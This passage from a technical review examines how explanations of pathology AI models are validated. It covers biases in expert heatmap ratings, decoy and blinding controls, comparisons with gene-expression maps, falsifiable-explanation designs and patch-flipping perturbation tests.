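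*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a review in which this could easily happen. The system classifies images of single blood cells with about 99% accuracy and explains its answers with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Three haematopathologists, who specialise in diagnosing blood diseases, each rated 50 heatmaps. The team describes the review as blinded, but it hid only the correct label, so the raters could see the predicted class and the model's confidence.

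The raters gave the heatmaps an average of 4.3 out of 5 for focusing on relevant regions of the cell, and 3.6 for providing enough information for a diagnosis. The first score may mean little, because about 95% of the heatmaps' weight across the full test set fell inside the cell, and a plain disc drawn over each cell might have received a similar rating.

The raters also judged whether the heatmaps matched the regions they would have used themselves, and reported strong overlap for 75% of the images. But they only pictured those regions and estimated the overlap while looking at the heatmap, which could have influenced them. Marking the regions before seeing the heatmap would have prevented this.

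Mehmood and colleagues' reading of their own heatmaps shows how flexible such judgements can be. They report strong highlighting over the large nuclei of blasts, the immature cells found in leukaemia, and consider this consistent with medical knowledge. Their measurements confirm the highlighting for one type of blast, the lymphoblast, where 75% of the weight fell on the nucleus. For myeloblasts, only 28% fell on the nucleus and 67% on the surrounding cytoplasm, and they describe this as diagnostically relevant too. If either pattern counts as confirmation, comparing the heatmaps with medical knowledge cannot show that they are wrong.

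An explanation's appearance also affects how easily experts can read it. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked 15 pathologists at a hospital in Augsburg to compare five tools on a model that assigns Gleason grades to prostate tissue. In 44 evaluations of ten slides, the pathologists ranked Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, first 29 times. Grad-CAM came second overall. Both highlight broad regions, while the three tools ranked below them colour fine detail. When asked whether the marked areas matched the regions of interest, the pathologists gave Grad-CAM++ an average of 3.95 out of 5 and saliency maps, the lowest-ranked tool, 3.30.

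This is useful evidence of how easy the displays are to read, but a broad region is easy to read whether or not the model used it. Even with the preferred displays, the pathologists had trouble separating the model's grade from the explanation of that grade. Some displays used red for the areas that most influenced the model's grade, and pathologists tended to read red as malignant.

### Approval of wrong explanations

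Manz and colleagues also unintentionally tested whether pathologists notice a wrong heatmap. Each tool had two displays, one for each grade separately and one that averaged over all the grades. The team discovered during the evaluation that Grad-CAM's averaged display was inverted, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least, but Grad-CAM still came second.

The pathologists may have ranked Grad-CAM based on its other display, which was correct and which most of them preferred. A better comparison is how often they preferred the averaged display, which was in 11 of 44 evaluations for Grad-CAM, where it was inverted, and in 13 of 44 for Grad-CAM++, where it was correct. Inverting the heatmap hardly affected how often they preferred it. The team concludes that pathologists like methods that highlight wide regions, which also suggests that they were responding more to the style of the display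 than to its content.

In 27 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the explanations made the model more trustworthy. But the team had chosen slides that the model graded accurately, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations would also have increased trust in wrong grades.

Mehmood and colleagues included 15 wrong predictions. They report that the raters' trust fell in nine of these cases, which they interpret as the heatmap exposing the error, and stayed the same or rose in the other six. However, the raters answered after seeing the correct label, so their trust may have fallen only because they knew the model was wrong. The paper also reports only two decreases in trust across all 150 images, which conflicts with the nine reported here. If the six cases are accurate, they are concerning, because the heatmaps did not reduce trust even when the rater knew the prediction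 was wrong.

How much an approval is worth depends on how often experts would approve an explanation if the model did not use the right features. Let $R$ mean that the model uses the right features and $A$ that the expert approves. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(\text{not } R \mid A)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(A \mid \text{not } R)}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and experts approve 90% of explanations when the model is sound. If they also approve 80% when it is unsound, an approval raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 53%. If they instead approve 20% when it is unsound, an approval raises that probability to 82%.

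Reviews usually report only an overall approval rate. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, showed three pathologists 100 outputs from a model for gastrointestinal cancer. On average, the pathologists judged that 86% of the outputs focused on the structures they would have used themselves. This figure is hard to interpret because the review included no deliberately wrong heatmaps. The pathologists also saw the model's outlines of the different tissues next to each heatmap, and may have been approving those outlines.

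### Claims of a new finding

Expert review is weakest when a tool appears to have found something new. A pathologist can recognise a known sign of disease but may be unable to tell an unknown one from an artefact, so a rejection is weak evidence that the finding is wrong. Approval is also weak evidence, because an expert can often think of a biological reason why a highlighted region might matter.

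The pathologists who examined the pancreatic cancer slides were in this position, so their failure to find a consistent pattern does not show whether the network had discovered something. For tumour cells near fat, the experts supplied a definition that they could use to measure this feature one patch at a time, rather than giving an opinion about a heatmap.

### Naming features and rejecting artefacts

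Defenders of expert review can reply that some of the work requires an expert, such as naming what a tool highlights and recognising a fold in the tissue or a stain deposit. Sun and colleagues needed this kind of help because their model relies on a vision-language model, which represents images and text in the same space so that software can measure how well they match. They noticed that it gave patches of fat high scores for "fibrous tissue". To find other errors of this kind, they retrieved five high-scoring patches for each concept, asked a pathologist whether the concept was present, and dropped the concepts that failed.

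A pathologist is well qualified to judge whether a score's label matches the tissue the score responds to, which is a narrower question than whether an explanation makes sense. The check matters because a label can be wrong even when the model's arithmetic is exact. If a score labelled "fibrous tissue" actually responds to fat, the reported size of its contribution may be correct, but the label will still mislead readers.

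Experts may also help to catch wrong predictions. Sun and colleagues showed their three pathologists four slides that the model had misclassified, among others. At least two pathologists were unsure about the prediction for each of the four and wanted further examination. In one case, the model had predicted a tumour from patches that contained only normal connective tissue. This is encouraging, but the paper does not report how often the pathologists doubted correct predictions. The pathologists may also have diagnosed the patches themselves, without help from the concepts.

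Reviewers tend to be more lenient when the question is broader. Sun and colleagues asked a pathologist to assess how much each concept contributed on average. The pathologist expected every tumour-related concept to count against a tumour in the normal slides, but some did not. The pathologist still considered the model effective and thought these explanations could build trust. If the team had made that expectation a requirement beforehand, the model would have failed to meet it.

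### A benchmark with descriptions written beforehand

Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) took this stricter approach in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*. They built SCOPE, a four-step tool that describes in words how a model tells two groups of slides apart, and MorphoRecoveryBench, a benchmark that compares such descriptions with established knowledge.

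1. An attention-based MIL model averages a slide's patches into a list of numbers $z$, and a linear classifier with weights $w$ turns this list into a prediction.
2. A vision-language model converts each of 989 terms, such as "signet ring cell", into a list of numbers $c_k$ in the same space. The terms come from the captions of pathology images. The team removed the names of diagnoses so that SCOPE could not simply repeat the label.
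3. SCOPE approximates $z$ as a combination of a few terms. After centring the image and text representations, it chooses weights $u_k \geq 0$ that minimise

$$\left\lVert z - \sum_k u_k c_k \right\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k u_k$$

The second part penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which leaves about 25 terms per slide.

4. Term $k$ contributes $u_k (c_k \cdot w)$ to the output. SCOPE averages these contributions over all the slides, and a language model summarises them in one to three sentences.

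The contributions add up to the classifier's output, apart from a constant and a remainder that the terms do not capture. When the team left out the remainder, the model's average chance of ranking a random slide from one group above a random slide from the other fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. This result does not depend on anyone finding the description plausible, and it suggests that the terms account for most of what the classifier uses to rank slides.

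Most of MorphoRecoveryBench's seven tasks involve telling tumour types apart. The team wrote reference descriptions for 11 groups of slides, using published sources such as the World Health Organization's tumour classification. A pathologist then removed vague or generic features. For example, the reference for squamous lung cancer lists keratin production, round whorls of keratin called squamous pearls, and bridges between cells.

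A language model splits each generated description into separate claims and checks them against the reference. Precision $P$ is the share of claims that match the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of reference features that the description includes. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. One of SCOPE's descriptions of squamous lung cancer included two of the three reference features, but only 30% of its claims matched the reference, so its F1 score was 0.41.

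To learn how well a meaningless description would score, the team also drew terms at random, gave them random weights, and had descriptions written from them and judged in the same way.

| How the terms were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Dense: all terms, scored by their similarity to each patch | 0.11 |
| The 25 most similar terms for each patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse, for each patch | 0.47 |
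| Sparse, for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

A score of 0.11 was statistically indistinguishable from chance, though it might look like a modest success without the random baseline. For basal-like breast cancer, random terms scored 0.23 and the dense method 0.20. The reference for this group lists many features and the judge had instructions to accept loose matches, which probably made chance matches more likely.

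The dense method's failure shows that an explanation can be faithful to the numbers a model uses and still describe the tissue wrongly. Its classifier was reasonably accurate and worked directly with the concept scores, so its explanations could report each score's contribution exactly. But the names of the scores were unreliable. In a separate test on kidney images, an average of 83 terms responded to any given feature. Patches with clear cytoplasm, for instance, also scored highly for "corp ronds", a type of abnormal skin cell. Sparse scoring, which makes the terms compete, reduced the average to 1.9 but was worse at detecting the correct feature.

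One pathologist checked 47 of the descriptions claim by claim. The dense descriptions averaged an F1 of 0.07 by the pathologist's marks and 0.05 by the automated judge's, while SCOPE's averaged 0.44 and 0.52. Across all 47, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. Part of this agreement comes from the wide gap between the good and bad methods, which any competent judge would notice. The pathologist did not check any of the random descriptions, so there is no human baseline to compare with the automated one.

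The pathologist found two common kinds of error. In the first, which the team calls confabulation, the description includes a feature that does not belong in the organ. SCOPE's description of clear-cell kidney cancer included every feature in the reference, but added sebaceous differentiation and acanthosis, which are features of skin. The second is a mismatch in detail, because the references give a class's typical features in broad terms while SCOPE's descriptions tend to be specific. Its description of squamous lung cancer included dead tissue, which counted as an error because it was not in the reference, even though it may well have been present.

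A correct description can also miss reference features that are rare in a collection of slides. When the team applied the same models to a second collection, the average score for basal-like breast cancer fell from 0.52 to 0.31. The second collection had only 261 slides for this task and may not have included the full range of features. This cancer is also harder to predict from tissue, so the description may have been worse.

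SCOPE's average of 0.50 therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to the tool. The classifier may have used shortcuts, or real features that the references omit. SCOPE's vocabulary also contributed to the shortfall. When the team added terms for missing reference features, the average rose to 0.55, and the score for liver cell cancer rose from 0.50 to 0.72. SCOPE cannot report a feature it has no word for, which is a particular problem if the feature is new to pathology.

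Lazard and colleagues also used SCOPE on 26 molecular tasks without reference descriptions, producing 34 hypotheses about what the relevant tissue looks like. For head and neck tumours with HPV, its description included tightly packed dark cells and many lymphocytes. This broadly fits earlier findings, including the immune cells that Hense and colleagues found at the border of one such tumour. But the description also included surface crusts and a resemblance to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. SCOPE mixed correct features with confabulated ones on the benchmark too, so the familiar features do not make the others more credible. The team suggests that experts grade the proposed features on new slides, and that the grades then be tested for an association with the label.

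### Controls for a sound review

Four controls would make an expert's approval more informative: hiding the model's prediction, including decoy explanations, having several raters judge the same cases, and deciding beforehand which features a good explanation should show. None of these reviews used all four.

| Review | Prediction hidden | Decoys or random baseline | Shared cases | Expected features fixed beforehand |
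|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manz and colleagues | No | By accident | Yes | No |
| Mehmood and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Only a list to choose from |
| Lazard and colleagues | Not applicable | For the automated judge only | No | Yes |

Hiding the prediction prevents raters from looking for evidence that supports it. Before they see the explanation, raters should also record which regions or features they would use. Sun and colleagues came close to this by having the pathologists choose concepts themselves instead of approving the model's choices. A harder test would be to show raters only the explanation and ask them which class the model predicted.

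Decoys let researchers estimate how often experts approve an explanation that they should reject. A decoy should look like the real explanations, because pathologists who prefer broad regions might otherwise reject it for its style. With few decoys, the estimate is imprecise. An expert who rejects all of 20 decoys could still have a true approval rate for decoys of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

A decoy made by inverting a heatmap tests whether raters pay attention to what it highlights. A decoy from a network with random weights tests whether their approval depends on what the model has learned. A third decoy, an accurate heatmap from a network trained to use a known shortcut, tests whether they would notice an unsound model. Raters could reject the inverted heatmap and still miss the unsound model.

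If raters judge the same images, differences between raters can be separated from differences between images. Mehmood and colleagues gave each rater a different set of 50 images to cover as many as possible, and acknowledge that this prevented them from measuring agreement. If one rater had given higher scores than the others, the reason could have been leniency or better heatmaps. Feng and colleagues had all three pathologists judge the same 100 images, and the pathologists disagreed on about 12% of them. If each had approved a random 86% of the images, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so their verdicts depended on the images. They disagreed mostly where the tissue had blurred boundaries. With 150 images, one compromise would be for all three raters to judge the same 30 and split the other 120, so that each judges 70.

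Fixing the expected features before reviewers see the explanation prevents them from justifying whatever it shows. Mehmood and colleagues could have specified how much of the heatmap's weight should fall on the nucleus of a myeloblast, and 28% would then have been either a pass or a fail. The specification can still be wrong, for the reasons that Oliveira and colleagues give, but other experts can examine and dispute a written standard. Experts cannot write a standard in advance for a feature that nobody has described, but once a tool's output suggests one, they can define it and look for it on new slides without knowing the patients' labels.

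## Checking an explanation against a second measurement of the same tissue

Even a standard that experts write in advance depends on what they already know. Researchers can also check a heatmap against a second measurement of the tissue that the model wasn't given, such as an antibody stain or a map of gene activity. If the highlighted patches differ from the rest on this measurement, the heatmap has picked out a real difference in the tissue. Nobody has to judge the heatmap by eye, and the measurement may show things that a pathologist can't see on an ordinary slide.

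Bouzid, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used an antibody stain as the second measurement in *Enabling large-scale screening of Barrett's esophagus using weakly supervised deep learning*. Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, is marked by goblet cells, which an antibody against the protein TFF3 stains brown. The team trained a network with attention on slides that had only the routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and one diagnosis per slide. They aligned each slide with an adjacent slice of tissue stained for TFF3 and calculated how much of each patch was brown. Across 50 positive slides, the correlation between attention and brown staining averaged 0.35 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.84.

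The team also trained a network on the TFF3 slides themselves. Brown staining is the obvious cue on those slides, yet the correlation was 0.28, even lower than the average of 0.35. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on something else. One stained goblet cell can be enough for a positive diagnosis, so a network may need only a few of the brown patches.

Some of the mismatch also came from the comparison itself. Stray or faint staining made the brown areas hard to measure, and neighbouring slices sometimes had missing pieces or ragged edges. The team suspects that in some pairs the TFF3 slice contained goblet cells and the H&E slice did not. In those pairs, a network that detected no goblet cells in the H&E slice would have been correct, but its answer would have been counted as an error.

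### Mapping gene activity

An antibody stain usually shows one protein, whereas spatial transcriptomics measures the activity of many genes at known positions in the tissue. Cells copy active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene indicates how active it is. In Visium, a widely used commercial system, a technician lays a thin slice of tissue on a surface covered with thousands of small spots. Each spot captures the RNA above it and tags it with a code for that position. Sequencing the tagged RNA produces a table with a row for each spot and a column for each gene. Software then aligns the spots with a photograph of the stained slice and cuts out an image patch around each spot.

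In HEST-1k, a public collection of 1,229 samples that *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) describes, each patch is 112 micrometres wide and a Visium spot is 55 micrometres across, so the spot covers only about 19% of its patch. A model may respond to cells in a corner of the patch, where nobody measured RNA.

Misalignment adds to the problem. If the image shifts by half the width of a spot, only 39% of the area that the software assigns to the spot is actually above it. This does little harm if gene activity is similar over a large region, but it can hide a match with small, scattered groups of cells. Xenium, a newer system, records the position of individual RNA molecules, though only for a chosen panel of genes. Even with Xenium, *ST2HE* (2025) reports small shifts, rotations and differences in scale between two images of the same slice, because the images come from different imaging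 processes.

### Attention and gene activity in glioblastoma

*Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (June 2026) is the most systematic use of such data to examine attention. The team trained attention-based MIL models on 433 slides from 171 patients to predict five genetic alterations in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They trained separate models with each of five pathology foundation models as the encoder, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of tissue images. As a baseline, they used ResNet50, an older network trained on everyday photographs.

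They then applied these models to 18 other glioblastoma samples with Visium data, about 69,000 spots in total. In each sample, they compared the 10% of spots with the most attention to the 10% with the least, using 87 signatures. Each signature is a single gene or a set of genes that together indicate a process or a type of cell.

The team expressed each difference as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

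$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

Dividing by the spread $s$ lets us compare signatures measured on different scales. A $d$ of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart, and a $d$ of 0 means they are equal.

| Kind of signature | Number | Average $d$ | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways (genes that work together in a process) | 13 | 0.329 | 78% |
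| Glioblastoma subtypes | 4 | 0.295 | 79% |
| Glioblastoma gene programmes | 14 | 0.194 | 72% |
| Cell types | 12 | 0.068 | 37% |
| Single genes | 44 | 0.055 | 25% |

These differences are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.329 means that a random high-attention spot has a higher pathway score than a random low-attention spot 59% of the time, compared with 52% for a $d$ of 0.055 and 50% by chance. Comparing only the top and bottom tenths also makes the relationship between attention and pathway score look stronger than it is across all the spots. If that relationship is linear, a $d$ of 0.329 between those tenths corresponds to an overall correlation of only about 0.09.

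The paper concludes that attention follows the joint activity of many genes more than that of individual ones. But averaging could explain part of the gradient. Suppose that every gene in a set has a $d$ of 0.055 and independent noise. Averaging $n$ genes leaves the difference unchanged but divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the set has a $d$ of $0.055\sqrt{n}$. With 36 genes, this gives 0.33, about the same as for the pathways. Real genes in a pathway rise and fall together, which makes the gain smaller. Averaging also can't explain the whole gradient, because the cell-type signatures are sets of genes too and still reached only 0.068.

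The five pathways with the largest differences were DNA repair, two involved in cell division and two that supply cells with energy. All five are probably active where tumour cells are growing fast, so they may amount to one finding rather than five. The signature for tumour cells also had a $d$ of 0.224, while the one for T cells, a type of immune cell, had a $d$ of 0.002. A value that close to zero means that attention was almost unrelated to the T-cell signature. The paper describes this as a near-complete exclusion of T cells, but $d$ would have been negative if the models had given T cells less attention.

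Averages near zero can also hide opposite effects. High-attention spots had more activity in genes typical of neurons when the encoder was GigaPath ($d$ = 0.355) and less when it was H-Optimus-1 ($d$ = −0.200).

The study also tested whether smoothness is a sign of a good heatmap, using Moran's $I$, which is near 0 if neighbouring spots are unrelated and approaches 1 if they have similar values. ResNet50 produced the smoothest maps, with an $I$ of 0.595 compared with an average of 0.464 for the foundation models. But its average $d$ for pathways was only 0.161, compared with 0.363 for theirs. CONCH produced the least smooth maps and had a $d$ of 0.403. This is a useful warning for people who judge heatmaps by eye, because they may prefer smooth ones. However, the study compared only six encoders, and ResNet50 differs from the others in more than smoothness. It had not been pretrained on tissue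 images, and its models were the least accurate in the team's cross-validation, so they may have learned less.

### Attention maps from models near chance

One of the five targets was PDGFRA amplification, in which the tumour has extra copies of the PDGFRA gene. The models trained for this target alone did at best little better than guessing in cross-validation. Their chance of ranking a random tumour with the alteration above a random one without it was between 43% and 55%, depending on the encoder. On 107 patients from another collection, this chance was between 58% and 71%, so the models may have learned something, but the evidence is inconsistent.

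A model that can't predict the alteration still produces an attention map, and some spots will always rank in its top tenth. The map will usually have some biological pattern too, because the encoder gives similar numbers to patches that look alike, so a network that gives high attention to one patch of dense tumour will tend to give it to others. But the map can't show what in the tissue indicates the alteration. It may show what helped the network memorise its training patients.

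Models that perform near chance could therefore serve as a negative control. If their maps matched the gene data as well as those of accurate models, we would learn little from the match about how the accurate models make their predictions. The paper does not report this comparison. The control would be useful because the paper found that differences between the 18 samples accounted for much more of the variation in its results than the choice of encoder or target did.

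The paper also lacks another useful baseline, attention from an untrained network. With random weights, some networks would give tumour tissue more attention and others less, so these effects should roughly cancel out. The consistently higher attention to fast-growing tumour therefore probably comes from training. But training on almost any target could increase attention to tumour in general, since that is where the alterations are.

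### Overlap without use

Suppose a model weights patches only by how densely packed the nuclei are. If attention has a correlation of 0.5 with density, and density has a correlation of 0.6 with the activity of some set of genes, attention will typically have a correlation of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ with the activity of those genes, even though the model doesn't respond to anything specific to them. The glioblastoma paper acknowledges that its associations may reflect the alterations themselves or only visible features that happen to accompany them.

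In *Spatial transcriptome reveals histology-correlated immune signature learnt by deep learning attention mechanism*, Ng, Wong and colleagues (2025) found correlations of about this size but drew a stronger conclusion. They trained a network to predict survival in ovarian cancer, then searched 5,219 sets of immune genes for those that differed between patients with high and low predicted survival. In the tumour regions of two samples with spatial data, the most significant set correlated with the network's attention at 0.31 and 0.24. They suggest that the network predicts survival by detecting specific types of immune activity. However, one would expect the same correlations if the network responded to some other feature of the regions where immune cells gather.

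The paper reports extremely small p-values for these correlations, one of them around $10^{-56}$. These p-values assume that every spot is independent, but neighbouring spots resemble each other. With 3,800 independent spots, a correlation of 0.03 would be significant at the usual 5% level. If the tissue consists of ten fairly uniform regions, the correlation would have to reach 0.63. Two smooth maps can overlap a great deal by chance. The same objection applies to the percentages of significant results in glioblastoma. A fairer test would be to slide or rotate the attention map across the tissue many times and count how often the displaced map matches the genes as well as the real one does.

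The two measurements may also share faults, because they come from the same piece of tissue. If part of a sample is badly preserved, it may stain poorly and yield little RNA. A model that ignores pale tissue would then appear to give more weight to regions with active genes. Correcting for the total RNA in each spot would remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

Many earlier comparisons were even less strict. *Deep learning infers clinically relevant protein levels and drug response* places attention maps for HER2 and TP53 next to maps of the corresponding genes' activity and describes the two as notably consistent, but does not measure how well they match.

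### Heatmaps of predicted gene expression

The map is more closely linked to the model when the model's task is to predict gene activity itself. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) tried this with four breast cancer slides from HEST-1k and two genes, FASN and ERBB2. The experiment had four steps.

1. Divide each slide into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches, and add up the measured activity of the gene over all the patches in a region.
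2. Train a MIL model on three slides to predict this total from the image. The model never sees the values for individual patches.
3. Apply it to the regions of the fourth slide, and use an explanation tool to score every patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the scores and the activity measured in each patch.

The team repeated this, using each slide once as the test slide. Because the label is a sum, the right contribution of each patch, as far as the data show, is its own measured activity. Few other tasks on real tissue have such a clear reference.

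The predicted totals correlated well with the measured ones, at 0.80 for FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2 on average. The team compared attention with three other tools: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Hense and colleagues used on the HPV slide; integrated gradients, from the planted-signal tests; and "Single", which runs the model on one patch at a time and uses the output as that patch's score.

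For FASN, these three tools had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measured activity on three of the slides. On the fourth, LRP did worse than the other two. For ERBB2, the correlations were 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, 0.29 to 0.35 on another and 0.15 to 0.16 on the last. Attention consistently matched the genes' activity less well, which fits the paper's separate finding that attention is often unfaithful to the model.

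Single succeeds because a model trained to predict the total for a group of patches will, when given one patch, predict something like the activity in that patch. The correlation therefore mostly tests whether the model still works on a much smaller input. This is useful to know, but even a perfect explanation would match the genes badly if the model predicts badly. That makes the slide with correlations of about 0.15 hard to interpret, because the paper reports the model's accuracy only as an average over the slides.

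High correlations also don't show which visible feature the model used. If tumour cells produce most of the FASN, a model that only estimates how much of each patch is tumour could do well. The team chose the two genes partly because a model could predict them, so the experiment is a proof of concept, not an estimate of how often such maps are right.

### Searching an encoder for cell types

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, November 2026) uses gene data to test the encoder alone. Its benchmark, BioScore, tests whether an encoder has internal features that track particular cell types. It uses 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, measured with Xenium.

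The team breaks down the encoder's representation of each patch into sparse features, much as Donhauser and colleagues did for cell cultures, and sorts the features into 3,000 groups. It also maps 52 cell identities across the tissue using marker genes. Plasma cells, for example, have three marker genes, and a patch scores highly only if all three are unusually active. For each identity, the team then finds the group of features that matches its map most closely.

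Different kinds of cell often occur together, so a group that seems to follow plasma cells may really follow immune cells in general. BioScore penalises this. Let $\rho(g,s)$ be the correlation of group $g$ with identity $s$, and $\rho(s,s')$ the correlation between two identities. A group that follows only $s$ should still have a correlation of $\rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)$ with $s'$, for the same reason that attention to density produced a correlation with genes above. The benchmark counts only the excess:

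$$\text{excess} = \max\bigl(0,\ \rho(g,s') - \rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)\bigr)$$

Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells. The expected correlation between the group and B cells is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the actual correlation is 0.45, the excess is 0.15. The score for an identity is its correlation with the group, $\rho(g,s)$, minus a penalty of three times the root mean square of the excesses across all other identities. The penalty increased the number of different groups matched to the 52 identities from 34–43 to 46–51, depending on the encoder.

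The eight pathology encoders had BioScores between 0.299 and 0.371, and three encoders trained on ordinary images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. A more conventional test, which trains a simple model to predict each identity from the encoder's numbers, ranked the 11 encoders similarly, with an agreement of 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. BioScore picks the best of 3,000 groups and scores it on the same tissue, so its values are probably somewhat too high. Comparisons between encoders are safer because BioScore chooses from the same number of groups for each.

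The gene panels limit what the benchmark can test. They include many immune genes, so 31 of the 52 identities are immune cells. Fibroblasts and liver cells are missing because no panel measured their main markers. No encoder had a group that followed mast cells, which may be too small and scattered to affect the representation of a whole patch.

BioScore measures what an encoder represents, but a classifier built on that encoder may use only part of it. For example, GigaPath and H-Optimus-1 have BioScore results within 0.017 of each other, yet the models built on them in the glioblastoma study had opposite preferences for neurons. The penalty for correlated identities would also be useful in studies of attention, where it could show whether an apparent preference for one pathway is only a preference for tumour.

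### Explanations as hypotheses about the tissue

The glioblastoma study calls its approach hypothesis-free because it compared attention with many signatures without predicting which would match. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum take the opposite approach. In *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models* (2022), they argue that a heatmap becomes an explanation only when someone states a hypothesis that connects it to the tissue and that a further experiment could prove wrong.

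In their notation, a model takes the data $x$ from a sample and returns two things:

$$f(x) = (y, h)$$

Here $y$ is the classification and $h$ is something that people can interpret, such as a heatmap. The explanation is a hypothesis about how $h$ relates to the physical sample. It must concern the sample, not just the image, to predict the result of a measurement that nobody has made yet. In a stronger version, the model computes $y$ from $h$ alone, so $h$ can't be irrelevant to the classification.

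The team built a network of the stronger kind to detect bowel cancer in infrared images. Infrared microscopy records a chemical fingerprint at each point in the tissue, here at 427 wavenumbers, without staining or altering it. The network gives each pixel an activation between 0 and 1 and classifies the image by the average activation over the tissue. The team trained it with only a label for each image patch. They added a rule that favored activating only part of a cancerous patch, because otherwise the network could have activated the whole patch every time.

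The team hypothesised that activation marks tumour and its associated tissue. To test this, they stained the same slices with H&E after the infrared imaging and had a pathologist outline those regions. They measured the overlap between the activation and the outlined regions with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Over 25 slides, the average was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

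Schuhmacher and colleagues consider this good agreement and report that the activated area consistently lay inside the pathologist's outline. If so, a Dice score of 0.63 means that the network activated only about 46% of the outlined area, because $2 \times 0.46/(1 + 0.46) = 0.63$. The result is therefore much better evidence that activated tissue is tumour-related than that tumour-related tissue is activated. They attribute some of the shortfall to the difficulty of outlining tumours on these slides, where the stained images were of lower quality than usual.

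The test was also easier to pass than the word "falsifiable" suggests. The paper sets no score below which the hypothesis would have failed. The outlines include surrounding tissue without tumour cells if that kind of tissue does not occur in healthy samples, so activation near a tumour would often have counted as correct. A pathologist had also used the stained slices to select the training patches, so the second measurement influenced the training, although the test slides came from other patients.

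Even so, this design avoids one weakness of the attention studies. The network is built so that its answer depends on the activation map, so findings about the activated tissue are also findings about what determined the answer. It remains unclear which chemical or visual property activated a pixel.

The paper proposes a further experiment that would not rely on a pathologist's outline. A laser would cut the strongly activated areas out of a tissue slice, and a laboratory would sequence their DNA. If these areas are tumour, they should contain more of the mutations that cancers accumulate than areas with no activation. The same method could test a model that predicts microsatellite instability, by checking whether its map marks the regions where DNA repair has failed. The team did not carry out either experiment. Both would require a precise map, since a cut in the wrong place would mix activated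 tissue with the tissue used for comparison.

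## Tests that compare an explanation with the model alone

Gene maps, clinical labels and pathologists' opinions are evidence about the tissue, but faithfulness concerns the model, which researchers can run as often as they like. They can remove part of a slide, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. If a heatmap attributes most of the output to a region, but removing that region doesn't change the output, there is reason to doubt the heatmap. Perturbation tests like this don't depend on the slide's true label, so they also work on unlabelled slides.

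### Patch flipping

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, who compared heatmaps with gene activity in breast cancer, developed patch flipping, a four-step perturbation test for MIL models.

1. Rank the patches of a slide by their heatmap scores and divide them into 100 groups of equal size.
2. Remove the highest-ranked group, run the model on the remaining patches and record the output. Repeat with the next group until no patches are left.
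3. Restore the whole slide and do the same again, starting with the lowest-ranked group.
4. Take the area between the two curves.

If $f(X_m^{\text{low}})$ is the output after removing the $m$ lowest groups and $f(X_m^{\text{high}})$ the output after removing the $m$ highest, the score is

$$\text{SRG} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100}\left[f(X_m^{\text{low}}) - f(X_m^{\text{high}})\right]$$

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is large for a faithful heatmap, because the model's output drops early when removing the top-ranked patches first and stays high for a long time when removing the bottom-ranked patches first. A random ranking scores zero on average, because its reverse is just as random.

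For example, a simple attention model could take a slide with only four patches and output the weighted average of the patches' values.

| Patch | Attention weight | Output for this patch alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The output for the whole slide is 0.56. When a patch is removed, the model rescales the remaining weights so that they again sum to 1. Without B, for instance, the output is $(0.20 + 0.02 + 0.07)/0.7 = 0.41$. Suppose the output for an empty slide is 0. One heatmap colours the patches by attention. The other, from the tool called "Single", colours each patch by the model's output for that patch alone.

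| Patches removed | Single, highest first | Single, lowest first | Attention, highest first | Attention, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the gaps divided by four is 0.39 for Single and 0.03 for attention, so attention is hardly better than random. Attention ranks A first, but A's value is slightly below the slide's average, so removing A raises the output.

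Single has a built-in advantage in a model like this one. Removing a patch with an above-average value lowers the average, so removing patches in Single's order lowers the output at every step. Single also resembles the test, since both run the model on a slide with most of its patches missing.

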